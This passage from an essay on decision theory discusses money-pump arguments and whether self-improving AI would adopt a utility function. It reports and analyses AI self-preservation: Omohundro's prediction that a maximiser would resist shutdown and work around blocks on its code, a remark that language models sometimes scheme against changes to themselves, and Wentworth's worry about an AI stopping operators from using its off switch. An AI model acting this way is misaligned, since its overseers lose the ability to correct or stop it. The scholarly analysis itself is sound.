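- *He acts against his preference.* Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because a person's preferences should already include everything they care about. Before noon, the plan offered the player a better gamble than he would otherwise have had. After noon, the alternative is a certain $24,000, which he likes better than what the plan offers.
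- *Adopting the plan changes his preference.* He then wants to leave the switch at B, and he is safe. But if he has to change his preferences to be safe, Gustafsson argues, there was something wrong with the original ones.
- *Adopting the plan makes him unable to move the switch.* He can obviously still reach it. If he had glued it in place before noon, that would have been an extra option that the original game didn't include.
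- *He cares about keeping to his plans.* In that case, $24,000 with a broken plan is a different outcome from $24,000 without one. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and that whatever made it attractive before noon no longer applies.

These objections rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already passed up. In *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on LessWrong, Dalcy objects that this treats agents as if they had no memory. An agent could look at the whole sequence of offers, decide to avoid any outcome that counts as being pumped, and stick to that. Replying to a similar proposal in an online comment, Gustafsson accepts that the agent can remember what it turned down, but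 says it has no reason to let this affect its choice, because the earlier option is gone.

Some writers think separability is wrong. *On Money-Pump Arguments* argues that it fails for updateless agents, which choose the policy that looks best from their original point of view and follow it whatever they learn later. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why someone might want to be like this. A driver who is good at judging character finds a man stranded in the desert, and will take him to town only if he expects the man to pay him when they arrive. Once they are in town, the man gains nothing by paying, so he won't pay if he considers only what can still happen. The driver will realise this and leave him in the desert.

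A defender of separability can reply that the man has good reason to become someone who pays, but that paying is still irrational once he is in town. Which habit leads to better results is then a separate question from whether the act is rational, and it matters more to someone deciding what habits to form. The example doesn't transfer directly to money pumps, because the driver rewards the man for being predictable and the dean offers no such reward, although he might not bother with a professor who he knows will refuse.

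Thoma's *Advice for the Steady* (2017) offers a defence that applies to patches more generally. She argues that we should judge an agent's choices by its more basic desires rather than its preferences among whole outcomes. The professor wants rank and money, and his preferences among the contracts only summarise these desires. When the dean makes his third offer, following those preferences would leave the professor with the rank he started with and $60 less. So he can go against his preference because of something else he cares about. He could also change the preference for a while, since the same desires might be compatible with several sets of preferences.

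Thoma thinks this permission has a limit. Some agents also want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. Making exceptions would frustrate that desire, so they have a reason to give up the cycle for good. For agents without that desire, a patch may be perfectly rational. Gustafsson assumes that preferences already take everything into account, so he would not accept that the professor's preferences are only a summary. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what a preference is.

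Rabinowicz thinks that being resolute is useful but that rationality doesn't require it. Resoluteness is a form of self-control, which people have to different degrees and usually find easier over short periods. He compares a person at different times to a couple who share their property but make decisions separately. In his example, the wife prefers Bangkok to Cardiff and Cardiff to Amsterdam, while the husband prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok. They have tickets to Cardiff. For a small fee each time, a travel agent persuades the wife to switch to Bangkok, the husband to switch to Amsterdam, and the wife to switch back to Cardiff. The couple have paid three fees for nothing, although neither has circular preferences or has made an irrational choice.

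He suggests that an agent should consider only the plans it expects to carry out. If the player knows he will give in after noon, leaving the switch at B isn't a real option, and he should leave it at A. If he can trust himself not to give in, he can have the gamble he wants.

### Changing the preference

The professor could also get rid of the cycle altogether. This would be a repair and not a patch. Reversing any one of his three preferences is enough:

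| Preference he reverses | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Assistant over full | Full, associate, assistant |
| Associate over assistant | Assistant, full, associate |
| Full over associate | Associate, assistant, full |

Each of the three repairs puts a different contract first, and all three satisfy the axioms equally well. To choose between them, the professor would have to decide how much salary he would give up for higher rank. The student whose preferences Lichtenstein exploited got stuck at the same step.

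The player has a similar choice. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $27,000 a utility of 1. If he gives $24,000 a utility above 33/34, or about 0.97, he should choose the $24,000 option both before and after noon. If he gives it a lower utility, he should choose the gamble on $27,000 both times. Both repairs satisfy independence.

A repair may also discard something the agent had good reason to care about. Rabinowicz discusses a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never makes a visible difference to the grass, so it always seems worthwhile. But enough crossings ruin the lawn, and the people who use it would rather have the untouched lawn than all the time they saved. They could remove this cycle in their preferences by deciding that one particular crossing makes things worse, although nobody can see the difference, or by deciding that the time saved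 was worth losing the lawn. Rabinowicz concludes that circular preferences may have good grounds when options differ in several respects, and that exposure to a money pump isn't enough to show that they are irrational.

### Whether patches add up to a utility function

Suppose the professor leaves his preferences alone and adopts only the rule of never going back to a contract he has given up. Where he ends up depends on where he begins:

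| First contract | Second | Third, where he stops |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Assistant | Associate |
| Assistant | Associate | Full |
| Associate | Full | Assistant |

If he starts with the full professorship, he ends up refusing to exchange the associate post for it, but if he starts with the associate post, he makes that exchange at once. No ranking fits both choices, so he doesn't act as if he were maximising utility, and neither does the pizza eater, who follows a similar rule.

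Suppose he instead treated each refusal as a lasting preference. After refusing to give up the associate post for the full professorship, he would rank associate above full from then on. Combined with his other two preferences, this gives the order associate, assistant, full, from best to worst, and his later choices among the three contracts would fit a utility function. Some writers on LessWrong call an agent "unlosing" if it starts with inconsistent preferences and settles each conflict when it is about to cause a loss. If such an agent had faced every possible choice and kept to all its answers, it would be an as-if maximiser, but its utility function would depend partly on the order in which the offers arrived.

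No real agent gets that far by trading alone, because a hundred options form 4,950 pairs and can be combined into an unlimited number of lotteries. The agent can save effort by working out some rankings from others. If it has settled on A over B and B over C, it can conclude that it should choose A over C before anyone offers it the choice. But it then has to work out what its past decisions imply, which is much closer to building a ranking than to refusing bad trades.

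Most of the other patches do not produce a lasting ranking. A player with foresight leaves the switch at A, so in that game he behaves like someone who prefers $24,000 throughout. The next day, in an ordinary lottery, he still chooses a 33% chance of $27,000 over a 34% chance of $24,000. He can avoid the host's first scheme every time, but he will still pay for the lock.

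## The argument that AI would adopt a utility function instead of patches

Foresight doesn't change the player's preferences, and he can't change them just by deciding to. A program that can rewrite its own code might be able to, and the best-known argument that AI would end up with a utility function starts from that difference.

### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued in 2007 that self-improving AI systems would all come to maximise expected utility, whatever design they started with. His company was working on such systems at the time. The argument has four steps:

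1. Inconsistent preferences or probabilities make a system waste resources that it could have used for its goals.
2. Evolution removes these faults only if they cause losses in situations that actually arise.
3. A system that can examine and improve itself will look for the faults in advance, including ones that have never cost it anything.
4. A system that has removed them all behaves as an expected utility maximiser.

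Omohundro calls these faults vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up a system's resources without any benefit by the system's own standards. The resources are space, time, matter and usable energy, which almost any goal requires, so a system can lose them even if no trader exploits it. His example is someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley, and who will therefore waste time and petrol driving in circles.

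Von Neumann and his successors started with axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro saw no reason why an AI that had developed in some complicated way would obey them. He thought it more convincing to show that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off, because this argument applies to a neural network as much as to a theorem-proving program.

His example of a fault that evolution missed is a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this fault because birds did not evolve among shiny bumpers. If they had, the males that ignored the bumpers would have left more offspring.

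Omohundro thinks human irrationality is similar, and appears in situations that were rare during our evolution. This explanation fits the choices Allais posed between large sums of francs. It fits preference cycles less well, because people must always have had to compare things that differed in several respects.

In his *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro added that markets have the same limitation as evolution. Competitors have a reason to find someone's inconsistencies and take his money, but this puts pressure only on the faults they are currently exploiting. A system that examines its own structure can also remove the other faults, though Omohundro said it has an incentive to do so only if this doesn't take too many resources.

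The professor with circular preferences shows why looking ahead might favour a repair over a patch. He adopted his rule against going back to an old contract in response to one dean. If he could inspect his own preferences, he would find the cycle behind the dean's scheme and could work out other schemes that exploit it. He could then write a rule against each scheme, or stop them all by removing the cycle.

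These four steps show only that an AI would act as if it maximised utility. Omohundro argues separately that it would adopt an explicit utility function. An AI's builders may leave its goals implicit in its algorithms. If the system can predict that later versions of itself will make further changes, it has a reason to state its goals clearly, so that those versions don't misread them. It also has to settle conflicts between goals. A program that plays both chess and checkers, for example, needs a way to weigh one game against the other. *The basic AI drives* (2008) therefore predicts in its abstract that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions.

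This second argument is about preserving goals and does not depend on money pumps. A utility function is one way to record those goals, but a system could also preserve them by passing on a clear list of rules, including its patches.

Omohundro cared about the conclusion because of how he thought a utility-maximising AI would behave. For example, a robot that maximised the number of chess games it won would resist being switched off, since it can't win while off, and would try to acquire resources at other people's expense.

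### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky's introduction on Arbital reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that an AI can modify itself. It relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which means one that does strictly worse than some other strategy the agent could have followed. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who trades fruit:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
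| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice bought two oranges for four apples each, then sold one for two apples and the other for three. No single exchange rate between the fruits fits these trades, which left her with the same number of oranges and three fewer apples. As long as she likes apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, however much or little she likes oranges.

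Yudkowsky describes a large family of theorems, each of which links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some part of expected utility theory. He compares them to spotlights shining on the same structure, and says no rival theory has nearly as many. Philosophers dispute whether the theorems prove this much. Yudkowsky himself presents expected utility as an interim answer to how a sufficiently advanced AI would look to us, at least approximately.

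He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if an AI far more capable than we are still had circular preferences somewhere because avoiding them took too much computation, we would have even less chance of spotting them, so the AI would still look coherent to us.

An AI with enough good patches could look coherent for the same reason. If its patches stopped every loss people could detect, nobody watching it could tell whether it had a utility function. Its remaining circular preferences might still matter, because another AI could be better than people at finding them.

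### One function or many patches

A utility function might also be less work than patches, for a human designer or for an AI that redesigns itself. As an illustration, suppose an agent must be able to choose between any two of its options. It can give every option a utility, or it can settle each pair separately and check all the sets of three for cycles:

| Options | Utilities | Pairs to rank | Triples to check |
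|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

An agent that assigns each option a utility chooses by comparing two numbers, so its preferences can't form cycles. Without utilities, it could easily have many cycles. If it settled each pair of 1,000 options by tossing a coin, about a quarter of the triples, or more than 41 million, would be cycles. To add one more option, an agent with utilities would need only one more number, while an agent without them would have to settle another 1,000 pairs and check another 499,500 triples for cycles.

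These figures overstate how much work patching takes. If the agent has decided which option it prefers in every pair, it can detect a cycle by counting how many others each option beats, without checking any triples. When there are no cycles, the best option beats 999 others, the next best beats 998, and so on down to zero. More importantly, a patch can work without finding the cycles. The professor's list of past contracts would have about 20 entries after 20 trades, whether there were three possible contracts or a thousand.

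The 1,000 utilities are also much harder to fill in than they look in the table. An outcome with 30 features that can each be present or absent has more than a billion possible versions. An agent could give each feature a value and add up the values, but then it would value a left glove equally whether or not it had the matching right glove.

Expected utility may be hard to calculate even when the utilities are easy to assign. A chess program can assign 1 to a win, 0.5 to a draw and 0 to a loss. But if there are about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking three moves ahead for both players means considering about 729 million sequences, and most games last much longer than that. The program therefore has to estimate the value of most positions, and its estimates may be inconsistent with each other. So an agent with a built-in utility function might need patches too.

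An agent may also not know what its utilities should be. A commenter on Anna Salamon's LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gives the example of designing a vase. The designer wants it to be strong, light, cheap and beautiful. Most optimisation methods need a single score, so before seeing any results she has to decide how much extra weight she would accept for more strength. She might learn what she prefers only by comparing several finished vases, so if she commits to a formula at the start, the highest-scoring vase could be one she wouldn't have chosen.

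Which approach takes less effort therefore depends on the agent's situation. A program that trades shares all day, purely for profit, can easily score its outcomes, and it gets so many offers that it would need a lot of patches. A household robot that rarely trades, and whose owner cares about many things that are hard to compare, might do better with a few good rules.

### Four reasons not to convert

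In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Omohundro's argument as one of five case studies. They agree that an AI could turn itself into an expected utility maximiser. If its only aim were to win at chess, every step could help it win, so its original programming would give it no reason to stop. But they don't think Omohundro has shown this is very likely, and they give four reasons why an AI might not do it.

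The first problem is the cost of removing faults. Omohundro accepts that real agents can't calculate the expected utility of every action, so they can be only approximately rational and would get only some of the benefits. This conflicts with the last step of his argument, which describes a system with no vulnerabilities left. Suppose a fault is likely to cost an agent $10 over its lifetime, and finding and repairing it would take $100 of computing. The agent should leave the fault alone, or use a cheap patch if there is one. An agent that follows this policy will always have some faults, and its choices may not fit any utility function.

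An agent might also lose some of its values by converting to a utility function. An expected utility maximiser will sacrifice anything that its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in something the function includes. For example, a city planner might write a formula for the value of a road scheme, with terms for cost and travel time, but forget that she also cares about old trees. If she always followed the formula, she would cut down an avenue of oaks to save drivers one second. An agent that doesn't fully understand its values could make the same mistake.

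A mistake in choosing the utility function could be permanent, because Omohundro expects a maximiser to protect its utility function from changes. If an agent loses $60 a year to money pumps, a 1% chance of losing something it values at $10,000 is an expected loss of $100, more than a year's savings from avoiding them. Omohundro recognises that a subtle change in a system's goals could be disastrous by its own standards, and concludes that the system will study itself carefully before making changes. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it might instead decide not to adopt a utility function at all.

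Their next reason is that people are exploitable but rarely lose much in practice, a point Beckstead also made. An AI that limited its losses equally well would have little reason to become fully rational. A maximiser might find small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't yet a maximiser needn't find them so.

However, small losses add up when an agent makes many decisions. A fault that costs one cent a trade would cost a person who makes 50 trades a year only 50 cents a year, but it would cost an AI that makes a million trades a day $10,000 a day. The comparison with people works best for an AI that trades about as often as they do.

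The last reason is social. Armstrong and colleagues think the case for becoming more rational is strongest when competitors are likely to exploit any weakness. In other settings, members of a group might agree to be less rational to hold the group together. For example, neighbours might help each other without keeping track of who owes what, and avoid anyone who calculates the value of each favour. Such an agreement needs some way to deal with outsiders and with members who secretly break it. But Laibson and Yariv argued that competition can also protect an inconsistent customer, because rival sellers undercut each other.

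Omohundro's prediction therefore depends on the unstated assumption that an AI gains more from being harder to exploit than it loses by adopting a utility function. Armstrong and colleagues identify two more assumptions behind the dangerous behaviour he expects afterwards. AIs with utility functions must be similar enough to allow general predictions, and they must pursue power and resources strongly enough to sacrifice everything else. Both assumptions are more plausible if the utility functions are simple. Armstrong and colleagues still find Omohundro's model useful as a simplification, like supply and demand curves in economics, because designers can explain how a particular AI would differ from it.

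AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly concludes that coherence arguments suggest there will be some pressure on advanced AI to become more coherent, but don't imply that it must satisfy the axioms. How far an AI would move towards coherence depends on how strong that pressure is compared with the drawbacks.

### Humans as a counterexample

Armstrong and colleagues also apply the argument to humans. Some philosophers hold that an AI could have any motivation that a human could have. If so, and if the drives Omohundro describes appear in almost any intelligent agent, most humans should have them too. But people aren't expected utility maximisers, and they don't often try to become more rational. Some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who thought learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. Others give up some mental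 ability for pleasures such as drinking.

Omohundro cited the human self-improvement industry, which he valued at $8 billion a year, as evidence for his prediction. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people who don't want to improve themselves must count as evidence against it. To keep his prediction, Omohundro has to assume either that advanced AIs would have different motivations from a large share of humanity, or that ordinary people would develop the same drives if they became superintelligent. They find this plausible but say he offers no real evidence for it.

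Commenters on *AI prediction case study 5*, the LessWrong post presenting the argument, objected to its examples. One pointed out that rationality is a means to other things, and that we should expect people to trade a means for an end. For example, a man may earn a salary so that he can spend it on things he wants, such as a trip to Tahiti. Similarly, someone who prefers an evening of wine to a clear head the next morning doesn't break any of the axioms. Another commenter suggested that people who avoid learning may be maximising utility under human constraints. Education takes up a large part of a short life, and most people care much more about the near future than the distant one. An AI might not have these constraints.

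The objection shows that the drinkers don't break the axioms, but people who make Allais's choices or have stable preference cycles do. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results partly support each side. Participants corrected many of their inconsistencies once they saw them, as Omohundro would expect, but left many others alone. We can't tell from this what they would do if they could edit their preferences as easily as a file.

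### Whether AI would start the process

Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that examines itself and tries to improve. *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”* points out that this requires a certain level of rationality, which not every AI will have or develop. For example, a program that learns to label photographs has no plans that a preference cycle could disrupt and no reason to look for one.

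Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, even for AIs capable of it. Omohundro thought self-improvement was almost impossible to prevent. If programmers blocked a system's access to its own code, he expected it to look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building another system to make the changes. But his argument assumes that the system wants to change itself.

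By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the work of building its successors. The most detailed public study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and was given access to internal data by Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks), and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has reason to buy more computing power for their experiments.

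The published accounts describe this work as ordinary machine learning research. Tadepalli models it as thinking of ideas, writing code to test them and running the tests. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data METR saw covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and benchmark scores. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, people had eight hours to speed up a script that gives an existing model further training. With Claude Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, got in eight.

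None of these accounts describes an attempt to replace a model's preferences with a utility function. This absence is only weak evidence about what happens inside the company, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Omohundro also described a system that changes itself to serve its own goals, whereas these models are helping a company build its next product. A model that found a preference cycle in its successor would have Omohundro's reason to remove it only if the cycle interfered with the model's own goals.

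### Other things a mind might become

In a post from around the start of 2025, Salamon asks whether every mind would become an expected utility maximiser if it got smart enough, or whether this is only one of several things that minds can grow into. She calls an agent that follows a fixed utility function for ever a "VNM-agent", after von Neumann and Morgenstern. Language models sometimes act a bit like VNM-agents, for instance by scheming to prevent changes to themselves. They might be converging on what any capable mind would do, or imitating stories people have written about AI.

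Salamon raises the same question about people, who sometimes calculate expected utilities because someone has told them it is rational. With practice, they may get better at it and believe in it more. Other ideals could reinforce themselves in the same way. She also considers a third possibility, that minds are heading towards something else that only looks like utility maximisation from close up, as the surface of a sphere looks flat from close up.

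Her tentative example of an alternative is an economy. It gets better at producing what people want, but it has no fixed utility function, because the people in it gain and lose influence. She credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that an economy can also violate independence, because the risk of an event can change what it chooses even if the event doesn't happen. Suppose the residents of a town bid to decide what replaces an empty shop. Those near the river have $100 and want a theatre, and those on the hill have $80 and want a gym. If there is no risk of a flood, the theatre wins. If there is a risk, the river residents first spend $40 on sandbags. If the river then stays low, they have only $60 left to bid, so the gym wins.

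Salamon isn't sure an economy is stable enough to count, because she doesn't know how it would protect itself from thieves and invading armies. But she also doesn't know how a maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

In the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes argued that, all else being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete agents that also care about other things. He regards this as true by definition, because he measures success by how much an agent affects the distant future. Salamon replied that such an agent might do best by creating others with different values. For example, a mind that cared only about one branch of mathematics might need results from several others. It could hire researchers who loved mathematics in general and let them work freely, because making them care only about its own branch would take constant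 supervision. The future would then contain many minds whose values differed from those of the agent that had won.

She also listed assumptions that she thinks people make when they apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to real minds. One is that an agent can choose whatever it likes without losing control of itself, although rulers who choose unpopular policies may lose power, and dieters may lose control of what they eat. Another is that an agent can't gain anything by changing what kind of agent it is, although people who adopt their friends' ethics may get more help from them. A third is that an agent cares only about results, not about how it makes decisions.

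Oliver Habryka, another participant, accepted that independence might be a real problem but thought the other assumptions were compatible with the axioms. In his view, the test is roughly whether somebody can make a Dutch book against the agent, and an agent could pass it without a built-in utility function. He thought people wrongly imagine that satisfying the axioms requires a particular kind of mind. Someone else suggested treating the threat of sure losses as one of several pressures on a mind, such as limited computing power and the need to cooperate. On this view, a pure maximiser is what we get if we ignore the other pressures.

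Habryka said that neither he nor current AIs know what they care about, and that both are many steps of reflection away from coherent values. But he would refuse to pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back, unless he enjoyed the rides themselves.

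## Whether avoiding sure losses requires a utility function

Habryka's test for satisfying the axioms was roughly whether somebody can make a Dutch book against the agent. The usual argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility also links satisfying the axioms to avoiding sure losses. On this argument, an agent that isn't an as-if maximiser will make choices that leave it worse off than it could have been, and a capable enough AI won't make such choices, so it must be an as-if maximiser. In 2023 the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales each criticised this argument. Thornley argued that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid every sure loss, and Bales argued that the drawbacks of avoiding every sure loss may outweigh the benefits.

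### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI often say that "coherence theorems" prove that avoiding sure losses requires a utility function. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems are about which preferences a utility function can represent, and neither involves trades or losses. De Finetti's theorem is about sure losses, but it constrains only probabilities, so the professor could have coherent probabilities and still go round his cycle of contracts.

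The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent will do after each thing it might observe. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Suppose a farmer has three policies, with these utilities:

| Policy | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 10 | 0 |
| Plant millet | 0 | 10 |
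| Plant potatoes | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between rice and millet averages 5 in either kind of summer, so it dominates planting potatoes. Potatoes also fail to maximise expected utility, whatever the probability of a wet summer. If that probability is at least a half, rice averages 5 or more, and otherwise millet does. More generally, by the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a probability above zero.

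However, the table already assigns a number to each outcome. If the farmer couldn't rank a good rice harvest against a good millet harvest, she would have no numbers to put in it. The theorem therefore assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, which is part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent trades. Thornley concentrates on completeness because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume it. He thinks Omohundro overlooked this axiom.

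### A loss that the agent can refuse

Suppose a man owns a cottage by the sea and can swap it for a flat in the city. He can't rank the two, and he doesn't think they are equally good either. If he did, an extra $100 with the cottage would decide the matter, and it doesn't. But he does prefer the cottage to the same cottage minus $100. A trader offers him two swaps:

1. The cottage for the flat.
2. The flat for the cottage, with a $100 fee.

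The man's preferences allow him to accept both swaps, which would leave him with the cottage and $100 less, but they don't require him to. The professor preferred every contract the dean offered him, whereas this man can refuse either swap without going against any preference.

Thornley proposes that such an agent should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. The man has given up the cottage, so he refuses the cottage minus $100 and keeps the flat. This is a patch, since his preferences are as incomplete as before. But unlike the professor's patch, which made the professor refuse a contract he preferred, it doesn't make the man act against his preferences, so Gustafsson's objection that doing so is irrational doesn't apply.

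The rule never requires the man to act against a preference if his strict preferences are transitive and he knows what offers are coming. Suppose he gives up the cottage and then has to choose between A and B, where A is worse than the cottage. The rule forbids A. Choosing B would go against his preferences only if he preferred A to B, but then B would be worse than the cottage too. If he had looked ahead, he would have seen that both were worse and kept the cottage.

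Gustafsson could still object that the man's preferences permit the losing swaps. That objection matters if we are asking which preferences are rational. But to predict what an AI will do, we need to know whether it will lose, and an AI that follows the rule won't.

The man also needs a way to avoid missing sure gains. Suppose the trader's second offer is the cottage plus $100 in exchange for the flat. If the man accepts only swaps he prefers, he will refuse to give up the cottage and never get the $100. Under Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, an agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. The man then ends up with either the flat or the cottage plus $100.

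No utility function fits his choices in general. In a simple choice between the flat and the cottage, he might pick either, whether or not the cottage comes with the $100. The flat would therefore need the same utility as both versions of the cottage, although he prefers one version to the other. One commenter suggested that such an agent behaves as if it rolled a die before each game to pick a utility function, then maximised that function until the game ended. Thornley said this roughly matched a known theorem.

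### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that the missing theorem was easy to supply. He said he could take a penny at a time from anyone with circular preferences. If someone couldn't rank two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and he didn't expect a person with no preference to object. He thought this established transitivity and completeness, and that the complete class theorem supplied the rest of the proof.

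Thornley answered that an agent with no preference between two things doesn't have to swap them whenever somebody asks. The man with the flat can refuse to swap it for the cottage minus $100 because he remembers giving up the cottage.

Yudkowsky compared this to pointing out that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. He wanted a concrete example of something powerful that wasn't a utility maximiser and wasn't dominated. He added that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money.

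Another commenter described an agent that follows Thornley's rule and prefers one basket of fruit to another only if it contains at least as much of every fruit and more of one. Suppose someone offers it ten bananas for an apple. It can't rank the two, so it might refuse, and it isn't obvious that refusing gives up a free gain, because the agent has no exchange rate between apples and bananas. But suppose it also knows that it can buy an apple back for five bananas. Making both trades would leave it with the same number of apples and five more bananas, so under the Caprice Rule it won't refuse both.

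Someone else argued that an agent with a single gap in its preferences is almost a utility maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have many gaps and behave quite differently. He also accepted that people who tried to build the most powerful agent they could, without understanding it well, might end up with something close to a maximiser. But he argued that if they built a powerful agent that wasn't a maximiser, the threat of money pumps wouldn't be a good reason to expect it to become one.

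### Committees and contracts

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, once argued that a system with incomplete preferences could be understood as a committee. Each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that such a committee would do better by completing its preferences. Their example is two people sharing a pizza:

| | Best | | | | Worst |
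|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
| David | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |

John and David swap their pizza only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they can't rank anchovy against either of the other toppings.

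Suppose they expect to share 80 pizzas. Twenty will be mushroom, with a chance to swap for anchovy, and 60 will be anchovy, with a chance to swap for pepperoni. Before the first pizza arrives, they sign a contract. John gives up his veto, and a random draw gives David a 1/3 chance of having to give up his:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Contract, David keeps his veto | 0 | 80 | 0 |
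| Contract, David gives up his veto | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Contract, average | 0 | 60 | 20 |

On average, the contract replaces 20 mushroom pizzas with 20 pepperoni ones, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. A utility function now fits their joint choices whatever the result of the draw. If David gives up his veto, pepperoni ranks above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni can have the same utility, because both rank above mushroom and below sausage. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because an agent with them can gain by changing them.

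Thornley replied that John and David need the contract only because they judge each swap separately. If they could foresee all 80 pizzas, they could agree to make all 20 swaps from mushroom to anchovy and 20 of the 60 from anchovy to pepperoni, which would give them the contract's average result without changing their preferences. If they are too short-sighted to do this, they won't know what they are missing and will have no reason to sign a contract. Thornley thinks the example shows that a far-sighted designer might want to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, and he accepts that AI training might do the same.

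Wentworth answered that an agent can care about the future without knowing which trades it will be offered. For example, when somebody offers John and David anchovy in exchange for mushroom, the two may not know whether they will ever be able to get pepperoni.

Thornley has partly conceded this point. Money-pump arguments usually assume that the victim knows which trades are coming, and he became less convinced that this assumption is reasonable when predicting what advanced AI will do. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C. Given a choice between A and C, it picks C. It then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, so it ends up two pennies poorer than if it had picked A at the start.

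If the agent had known about the later offers, it would have chosen A at once. If it didn't know, Thornley's rule would stop it from swapping C for B, because B is worse than the A it had turned down. That would save both pennies, but it would leave the agent with C when it prefers B. Thornley therefore allowed that there may be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences. The man with the cottage is in a better position because his rule requires only memory, so it stops him from losing $100 even if every offer is a surprise. But he may miss a gain if he can't tell that the flat would lead to it.

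### Whether the gaps would last

Petersen gives a formal version of Thornley's defence in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent at each point picks any acceptable plan that wasn't previously worse than another acceptable plan. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof also covers agents that know only the probabilities of future events, which answers part of Wentworth's objection. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle like the professor's.

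Unexpected offers can still make an agent behave as if it had filled some of the gaps in its ranking. Suppose the man swaps his cottage for the flat and expects no more offers. If someone then offers him the cottage minus $100 in exchange for the flat, he has to turn it down to avoid a sure loss, although he can't rank the two. After enough offers like this, he might seem to have a complete ranking.

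Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the man only ever deals in cottages and flats that come with different sums of money. He prefers more money with either kind of home, but no sum in the range makes him prefer a cottage to a flat or a flat to a cottage. However many offers he gets, he will still be free to choose between the best cottage and the best flat. In general, if the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank options within each group but not across groups, it will still be free to choose at least one option from each group.

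Petersen gives the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but Petersen says it has not acquired a preference, because it could have chosen either. Wentworth replies that if an agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences, it completed its preferences when it picked the plan.

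This matters because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Wentworth worries that such an AI might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then stop its operators from pressing it. He adds that he doesn't know how to solve the problem with incomplete preferences, so he may be missing something.

Another difficulty, which Thornley calls a serious limitation, is that an agent has less reason to protect a gap than a preference. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because if those changed, they would make choices that look bad by their current preferences. If the man came to prefer flats to cottages, he would start choosing flats every time, but he has nothing against choosing flats now. Thornley has suggested training an AI to want to keep its current pattern of preferences, but wouldn't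 want to rely on that.

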